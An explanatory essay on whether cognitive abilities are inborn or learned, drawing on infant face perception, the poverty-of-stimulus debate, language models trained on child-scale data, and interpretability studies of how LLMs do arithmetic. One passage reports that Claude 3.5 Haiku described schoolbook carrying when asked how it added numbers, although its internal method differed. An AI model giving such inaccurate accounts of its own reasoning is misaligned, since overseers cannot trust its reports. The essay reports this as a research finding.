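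This takes very little information. Two dark patches above a third fit on a 5-by-5 grid of light and dark squares, which takes 25 bits to describe. The calculation from Carmack's figures allows 320 bits for each of a million mechanisms. Such a circuit is also very close to what Byrnes and Marblestone mean by a steering subsystem. Arcaro and colleagues doubt that infants need even this much. They think an interest in movement and high contrast could be enough at first, because the faces an infant sees tend to move and come with food and comfort. But they did not test their deprived monkeys on faces in the first weeks of life, so they can't rule out Morton and Johnson's circuit.

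A bias of attention explains why the cortex learns about faces, but not where in the cortex this happens. In sighted people, the map of the retina might determine the location. That explanation works less well for blind people, so Ratan Murty and colleagues favour one based on long-distance wiring, in which the face area forms where the cortex has suitable connections to distant regions, perhaps including those that deal with other people. These connections exist whether or not the eyes work, so signals from the fingers could reach the same place. The face area's overlap with language in blind people also fits this explanation, since faces and words both matter for communication and sight may separate the two.

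Reading provides some evidence that wiring comes first. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin, Kanwisher and colleagues published scans of children taken at five, before they could read, and again at eight. Each child's connections at five predicted where the region for written words would later appear, although that cortex did not yet respond specifically to words. No one inherits a mechanism for reading, so the wiring only guided where a learned skill would develop. But five-year-olds have spent years looking at things and listening to people talk, and that experience may have shaped some of the connections.

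## Language: an inborn faculty or general learning

Yann LeCun, who led the work on the 1989 digit network, turned to learning machines as a student in the 1980s after reading a book about a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. Chomsky held that people are born with a capacity for language, while Piaget thought they learn most of it. In an interview excerpted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026), LeCun says he thought Chomsky had to be wrong because "we learn everything". Infants may well learn about faces by seeing many of them, but the same explanation may not work for the rules of grammar in Chomsky's argument, because children hear hardly any evidence for them.

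### The poverty of the stimulus

One argument for an inborn language faculty is the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences a child hears fit many different sets of grammatical rules, and parents rarely explain which sentences would be wrong. Yet children who grow up with the same language settle on essentially the same rules, mostly by about age five. Chomsky concluded that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be like, which he called Universal Grammar.

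The standard example is the way English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. "The boy can read" becomes "Can the boy read?" A child could explain this with either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as *can*, *has* or *is*) to the front.
- Move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

The two rules, moving the first auxiliary to the front and moving the main clause's auxiliary, give the same question for short sentences but different ones when the subject contains a relative clause. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "The boy who has talked can read." Moving the first auxiliary, *has*, gives "Has the boy who talked can read?", which is wrong. Moving the main clause's auxiliary, *can*, gives the correct question, "Can the boy who has talked read?" To get this right, a child has to treat "the boy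 who has talked" as a single unit instead of going through the words in order.

The wrong rule is simpler, and children rarely hear sentences that would show it is wrong. By one estimate, such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. But a child who has heard 10 million words, at about five words per sentence, has heard two million sentences, and up to 2,000 of them could still be of this kind.

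In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask a doll such questions. The younger children got 38% right and the older ones 80%. Many of the mistakes repeated an auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" A child might say this if they knew which auxiliary to move but forgot to remove it from its old place. But the two auxiliaries are identical, so one can't be sure which one the child copied. In 2008 Ben Ambridge and colleagues also reported that children occasionally do make the mistakes the simpler rule predicts.

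Even if the argument works, it shows only that children favour some rules over others before they have heard enough to decide between them. Every learner does this, because any finite set of examples fits countless rules. LeCun's digit network, too, had a built-in assumption about images. The dispute is over whether children's inborn preference serves only language. A tendency to group things into units within larger units, for example, might also help people plan a series of actions.

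Chomsky's inborn grammar also fits the million hacks view poorly. Mark Liberman, the linguist who runs Language Log, comments that Chomsky has long denied that either the individual or the genome acquired the foundations of language from experience. In 1988 Chomsky suggested that these foundations came from a mutation, or from physical laws that apply to any sufficiently complex brain. A mechanism with that origin would be special-purpose, but natural selection would not have built it up trick by trick.

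### What large language models prove

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks language models have settled the matter. In the 2023 preprint of *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, he writes that their success "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" in Chomsky's tradition. The published chapter, Piantadosi (2024), is slightly milder and refers only to "strong claims". He regards the models as genuine theories of language, related to older proposals that grammar consists of memorised constructions and is a matter of degree rather than strict rules.

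One could draw three conclusions from the models' success, each of which needs different evidence: that a general method can learn grammar, that children learn it by such a method, and that humans have no inborn mechanism for language.

The evidence that a general method can learn grammar is very strong. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PoSH-Bench, built from four phenomena that linguists often cite in support of Chomsky's argument, including questions with relative clauses. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with a similar ungrammatical one. GPT-5.4 was right more than 90% of the time in each of the nine categories. Its training text probably included linguists' articles about these rules, but the team generated the 4,500 pairs from templates, so the model could hardly have memorised the answers.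 Nobody put rules of English into transformers, though they have biases, as all learners do.

Most replies to Piantadosi concern what this means for people. In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir rejects the models as serious theories of how people handle language. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) object that humans learn from several orders of magnitude less data than the models do, and call this the central mystery of language learning.

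Estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five range from 6 to 60 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a figure of about 50 million. Large models typically train on trillions of words. At the child's rate of about 10 million words a year, hearing one trillion would take 100,000 years.

### Training on what a child hears

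The obvious experiment is to train a network on about as much language as a child hears. Yedetore and colleagues collected 9.6 million words that adults had said around North American children, and used 90% of them to train LSTMs and transformers. They then tested which of six versions of a question each network assigned the highest probability. For the statement "The dog who has seen a boy did try", each version began with *has* or *did*, followed by the statement without its first auxiliary (*has*), without its main auxiliary (*did*), or in full.

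The correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both kinds of network most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" They chose either the correct version or the one that merely repeats *did* 26 to 27% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions. On ordinary examples, the networks almost always began the question with the right word. When the subject contained a relative clause, they followed the simpler rule more often than the correct one. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they favoured a particular word wherever it appeared in the statement.

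Yang and colleagues used more text, between 10 and 100 million words of speech, stories and simple encyclopedia articles. Before training the 10- and 50-million-word transformers in the table below, they removed the sentences that directly showed the correct rule for questions or reflexives. The last column shows GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| | Children, younger to older | Word counts, 50M words | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M | GPT-2 |
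|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with relative clauses | 38% to 80% (ages 3–5) | 57% | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
| Reflexives (*himself*, *herself*) | 58% to 89% (ages 4–6) | 43% | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% |
| Limits on *who* and *what* questions | 55–67% to 78–93% (ages 3–5) | 61% | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% |

The reflexive items test whether a model follows the rule that "herself" must refer to the girl in "The boy said the girl likes herself." The last row covers questions such as "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", which English doesn't allow, though no one tells children this.

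A model that guesses scores 50%. The children's percentages are not directly comparable with the models' because the children had different tasks, some of which required them to produce a sentence. But children clearly get much better at asking questions with relative clauses between the ages of three and six, whereas the transformers got no better with ten times as much text.

Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words, and conclude that they can learn about sentence structure from indirect evidence. That conclusion is doubtful for questions, because a model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61% with the same 10 million words. It beat the transformer even though it cannot represent a long sentence's structure. The other two rows are better evidence, because the transformers beat the counting model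 on them and kept improving.

Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference. This is a problem for the usual form of Chomsky's argument, which depends on such examples being rare. A learner's inferences from all the other sentences may matter more.

The team also tried three ways of giving transformers help in advance. They trained one on sequences of nested brackets before it saw any English, tied another's attention to the grammatical structure of each sentence, and made a third concentrate on recent words early in training, to imitate a child's limited memory. Attention tied to grammar gave the best results on general tests. It also helped with questions and reflexives, but not with the limits on *who* and *what* questions. So building in grammar, at least in the forms the team tried, didn't produce a childlike learner.

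The largest effort to narrow the data gap is the BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023 and limits entrants to 10 or 100 million words. The 2026 contest added Dutch and Chinese to the original English (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Bazin and colleagues reviewed the leading entries from the first three rounds and related studies. GPT-BERT, from 2024, scored highest on BLiMP, a broad test of 67,000 sentence pairs. It chose the grammatical sentence 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

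That makes the models look closer to children than they are. Two thirds of GPT-BERT's training text came from outside the BabyLM collection, and a larger language model had written half of that outside text, as stories and lessons. In part of its training, GPT-BERT filled in missing words using the words on both sides, which a listener can't do. The best model that only predicted the next word scored 75%. Entrants may also train on the text repeatedly. Ten passes over 100 million words come to a billion words, twenty times what a child has heard by age five.

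*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the contest's only limit on computation is a cap of ten passes. Entrants can use larger networks or more arithmetic per word to make up for the missing text, but none has yet reached human scores that way. Slow computers are therefore unlikely to be the main reason machines need so much more language than children do.

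Bazin and colleagues found that models learned about as much grammar from Wikipedia as from speech to children, with no consistent advantage for either. They think this suggests that the models and children learn differently. They also conclude that the results neither refute Chomsky's argument nor prove that Universal Grammar is necessary.

Children also get information that text leaves out, such as tone of voice and what the speaker is looking at, though blind children learn language without visual help. Some other general method might learn from 50 million words what transformers can't. It is therefore still an open question whether children use such a method, and present networks are poor candidates for it.

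### Impossible languages

If inborn constraints help children learn from so little, there should be languages that children can't learn in the normal way. Linguists usually suggest languages whose rules depend on counting words. In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". A learner that did this would lack the constraints that narrow a child's choices.

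Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by altering English text and training a small GPT-2 on each version. They shuffled the words of every sentence in some versions and reversed all or part of each sentence in others. In a third group, the counting versions, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb instead of directly after it, so "They clean his very messy bookshelf" had its plural marker after "bookshelf". In each group, GPT-2 learned ordinary English, or the version closest to it, best. The differences were large for the shuffled languages but small for the reversed and counting ones.

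Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hard languages were hard for uninteresting reasons. One put the words of every sentence in random order, so there was no word order to learn. Another used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so it amounted to many languages at once. They argue that the languages that matter are those GPT-2 learned almost as easily as English, and that these support Chomsky. Hunter (2025) objects that the study never compared a counting rule with one based on phrases. Even in the version closest to English, the marker followed the verb, and a model can learn that rule without using phrases.

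Later results are mixed. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025), GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons across nine languages, about what one would expect by chance. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues found in *Anything Goes?* that GPT-2 could mostly tell each of 12 languages from its own impossible variants, but that some real languages were harder for it than impossible variants of other languages.

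Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when nearby words help to predict each other. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), McInnerney, Storks and colleagues isolated this effect with artificial languages that interleave several independent sequences, like a transcript that takes one word in turn from each of three conversations. Neighbouring symbols in these languages don't help to predict each other. GPT-2 took longer to learn them, and the delay grew with the number of sequences, but it eventually learned them almost perfectly.

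Larger models are even less sensitive. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared models by perplexity, their average uncertainty about the next word. A rule based on counting words raised GPT-2's perplexity by 33% over its English-like counterpart. The increase was 13% for a model with 3 billion weights and 1.2% for a model from another family with 14 billion. The two larger models had already learned ordinary language before they were trained on the altered versions, so they may have learned to convert these back into English, whereas a child has no earlier language to start from.

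The comparison also lacks reliable human results. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, point out that raising children with only an impossible language would be deeply unethical. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults real rules of Italian and invented, impossible ones. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, note in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that the adults learned the impossible rules about as fast and as accurately as the real ones. But as people improved, activity in Broca's area, a frontal brain region important for language, increased only for the real rules. Adults can presumably work out a counting rule as a puzzle, so their success is little evidence of how a two-year-old would handle it.

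Futrell and Mahowald conclude that language models are evidence against the idea that inborn preferences have to be absolute and specific to language, but not against inborn preferences as such. That seems right about what is necessary, but it leaves open what evolution actually provided.

### The brain's language network

Brain scans appear to favour a special mechanism for language. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, locates each person's language regions by comparing brain activity when they read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. These regions lie in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. In 2011 she, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher reported that most of them respond little or not at all to arithmetic, memory tasks or music. Later studies found that reading computer code also depends mainly on other regions.

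Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe damage to the left side of the brain who could no longer use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence. They could still solve arithmetic problems with brackets, and knew that 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. Adults can evidently handle some kinds of nested structure without their language network.

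This is good evidence that language is separate from reasoning in adults, but it doesn't show that the separation is inborn. Learning alone can produce separate machinery, as it does for reading and in the networks trained on both faces and objects. In 2022 Saima Malik-Moraleda, Fedorenko and colleagues found the language network in much the same place in speakers of 45 languages from 12 families. An inborn grammar would explain this similarity, but so would general learning in regions that happen to have the right connections to hearing, speech and memory.

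One woman grew up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of damage before or soon after birth. Greta Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that her language is normal and that she processes it on the right side of the brain. Her left frontal lobe is intact, but its usual language areas did not respond to language. These areas apparently need input from the temporal lobe to become language areas. Her case and the language responses in blind people's visual cortex make it unlikely that people are born with a complete grammar circuit in a fixed place in the brain. They don't rule out a weaker inborn preference that either side of the brain can use.

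Humans must differ from other animals in some inborn way, since animals that grow up among people don't learn to speak in full sentences. One commenter on Language Log took this as support for Chomsky, and another answered that there are many skills only humans can learn. A larger cortex, a talent for imitation or a stronger interest in other people could each be part of the explanation, though none of them is a mechanism for grammar.

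Deaf children in Nicaragua provide better evidence that children contribute structure of their own. They had no common language until schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s, and then they created one. Ann Senghas and colleagues reported in 2004 that the first signers usually showed something rolling downhill in one movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Children who joined later learned from these signers but split the event into two signs, one for rolling and one for going down, which they had not copied from the adults around them. A preference for breaking things into reusable parts would explain this, but no one has shown whether that preference is specific to language. The claim that humans have no inborn language mechanism therefore goes well beyond the evidence from language models or brains.

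## What a simple training rule builds inside a network

A short program can train a neural network, yet the finished network may contain thousands of special-purpose mechanisms that nobody designed. A brain could therefore look like a million hacks even if evolution supplied little more than a way to learn. Arithmetic is a good test of this idea because every sum has a known answer and several known ways to reach it.

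### Thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They gave it problems such as 226 − 68 and looked for the parts that produce the answer. To test a part, they replaced its output with the output it gives for an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much this shifted the model from the right answer towards the unrelated problem's answer. The parts that mattered in this test accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 units in each of the 16 later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's units, were enough to produce the right answer.

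Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. That unit can't single out 158 by itself, but several units together can. Suppose one other unit favours answers that end in 8 and another favours answers between 140 and 160. Then 158 is the only number that all three favour. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such rule. They drew up the list of possible rules themselves, so the categories the network uses may be different.

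About 45% of the important units for each operation matter only for that operation. Together, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division must therefore use about 7,500 to 9,300 different units, though many follow similar rules. Unlike with a mixture of experts, nobody even decided that this network would have separate parts.

Switching off all the units for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules often still produced the right answer, much as Minsky's other cues to distance still work when one fails. The team then switched off the units whose rules applied to each particular problem. In Pythia, another of the four models, switching off 25 of these units per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Switching off randomly chosen units from the same pool did much less damage.

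Pythia's developers had saved copies of it during training, so the team could also see how the rules formed. The rules built up gradually, and the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already depended on them.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a single sum in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small model from 2024. A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network that was easier to read. The substitute has 30 million "features", each active for few inputs and often easy to describe.

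For 36 + 59, the model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit. In the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the right answer.

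The team tested this by suppressing features in the real model. Without the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The result is not always so neat. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91.

When the team asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues say the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add separately. Carrying may not be an exact step inside such models. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites evidence that wrong answers to long additions are often off by one because noise pushes an internal signal for carrying across the boundary between two digits.

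The feature for adding 6 and 9 is narrow, but the model uses it in many contexts. It was active on a table of astronomical observations, where one observation began at minute 6 and would probably end at minute 45, since the previous ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes. It was also active on a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, which puts volume 36 in 1995. When the team swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. *Assign and Add* (2026) found similar reuse in a small transformer, which uses the same addition circuit for plain numbers and for variables that stand for numbers.

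Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The rest of the network could be tidier or messier than these examples. The model also had to answer without writing out any steps, and it is more than two years old.

### Addition on a clock face

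Training can also produce one compact method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, using cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is the number of times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to 113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with a formula from school trigonometry:

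cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

A similar formula gives the sine. Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower if it is wrong.

With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. If k is 14, an answer off by 8 is 8 × 14 = 112 steps round a circle of 113, nearly a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer off by 8 gets about 1.4.

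When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares how such frequencies emerge to a lottery among the network's random starting weights.

At first the network memorised its 3,800 or so examples and did badly on all other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The clock method had been developing gradually while the network still relied mainly on memorised answers, although the change looked sudden. The training rule also shrank all the weights slightly at every step, which eventually removed the memorised answers. Without this shrinking or something similar, grokking did not occur.

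### Many rules or one method?

Large language models may be more like this small network than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, and a slightly newer version of Llama 3. They found that the models represent each number from 0 to 99 by its position on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line for its size. They call this shape a helix.

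To test whether the helix matters, they took GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and replaced its representation of a number with the matching point on the helix. That point can be specified with nine numbers, yet it had about 86% of the full representation's effect on the answer. They conclude that the models add by the clock method.

The two teams found thousands of narrow rules and a single method in the same models, but they may be describing the same machinery at different levels. Suppose a unit receives the signal cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) from the circle that repeats every 10. The signal is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for other digits. If the unit becomes active only above 0.9, anyone who examines it alone will find the rule "the answer ends in 5". Ten such units, one for each final digit, would look like ten rules, though they all use the same circle.

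This probably isn't the whole explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, and they accept that the clock method may be one of several that work together. The helix also explains other operations less well, with only about 66% of the full effect for multiplying by 1.5. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still lists the bag of heuristics and the geometric account as alternatives, along with several others.

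The same problem arises with brains. Researchers who record from one cell at a time may find many separate mechanisms where researchers who look at patterns across thousands of cells find one.

### When training finds a general method

Recent work on small networks has found that the variety of the training examples is one of several factors that determine whether a network learns a general method or narrower rules. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves that, under simplified conditions, a transformer learns a shortcut based on position if its examples vary too little, and a more general mechanism once their variety passes a threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two thresholds. Above the lower one, the network reaches a general solution during training, but it keeps that solution permanently only above the higher one.

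Training on harder examples can make a network learn a worse method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), networks had to work out which points in a diagram were connected by a path. A transformer can follow paths only up to a certain length, which increases with its number of layers. The networks relied on rules of thumb when many of the training examples exceeded that limit, and relied more on the general method when the researchers gave more weight to examples within it. The same examples might therefore teach the general method to a network with many layers but only rules of thumb to one with few.

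The way a network receives numbers also affects what it learns. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained networks only on addition. Some had to produce long answers in pieces of up to three digits. For 123,456 + 654,789, the last piece is 245, the last three digits of 456 + 789 = 1,245. This is addition on a clock with 1,000 hours, and these networks developed circles. When each number fitted into one piece, several methods worked, and the choice of training rule affected which ones the network learned. The sums that Nikankin's and Kantamneni's teams studied were all of this one-piece kind, so it would not be surprising if their models mixed several methods.

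What a network learns also depends partly on its random starting weights. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, using the same examples in the same order but different starting weights. All of them learned to sort lists of that length, but some needed only one of their two attention layers to do it. Those networks failed on longer lists, and also on short lists of consecutive numbers, which rarely came up in training. The networks that used both layers sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

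The simpler solution generalised less well here, but when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the simpler solution generalised better.

### Evolved and learned modules

In an online discussion, Byrnes distinguished modules that evolution specified from modules that learning formed. He argues that the general learner view is right if the genome builds one large learning procedure, even if the trained brain turns out to consist of separate modules. On the rival view, the genome builds separate procedures for understanding living things, physical objects, other people and so on, each of which may also learn.

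Only modules that the genome specifies support the million hacks view as people usually mean it, because an AI developer might have to supply those. Llama's developers got thousands of units for arithmetic without designing any of them, and Dobs and colleagues got units for faces and objects the same way. If the brain's modules came from learning, an AI developer needs to supply the learning procedure and suitable experience, but not the modules.

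People learn hacks too. Many adults know that 6 + 9 is 15 without working it out, and they learned this rather than inherited it.

Some abilities may involve both kinds of module. To copy how infants learn about faces, a developer might have to supply a small circuit that directs attention to faces, but could let training form the face area.

In 2019, Rohin Shah similarly said that systems trained by reinforcement learning "look like a grab bag of heuristics that correlate well with obtaining high reward", and he expected the heuristics to become more general as AI improved. Lindsey and colleagues found some support for that expectation when they compared the features active on the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. Shah also thinks people can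 learn many tasks quickly because of only a few underlying factors, such as the ability to absorb culture. This is compatible with his description of trained systems, because a mind can use a few general abilities to learn many tricks.

These experiments show that a system can acquire modules by learning, but they don't show that human brains acquired theirs that way. Brains start with some inborn wiring and may not use anything like backpropagation.

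Direct comparisons of how people and networks learn are still rare. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), each of 207 small networks received the same 240 examples, in the same order, as one human volunteer. The examples followed a main rule with some exceptions. People and networks both learned the rule first, and both became somewhat worse at it when they later got better at the exceptions. They also used similar strategies at each stage. The networks had only three inputs, each with two possible values, so these results are only weak evidence about how a brain learns to recognise a face or understand a sentence.
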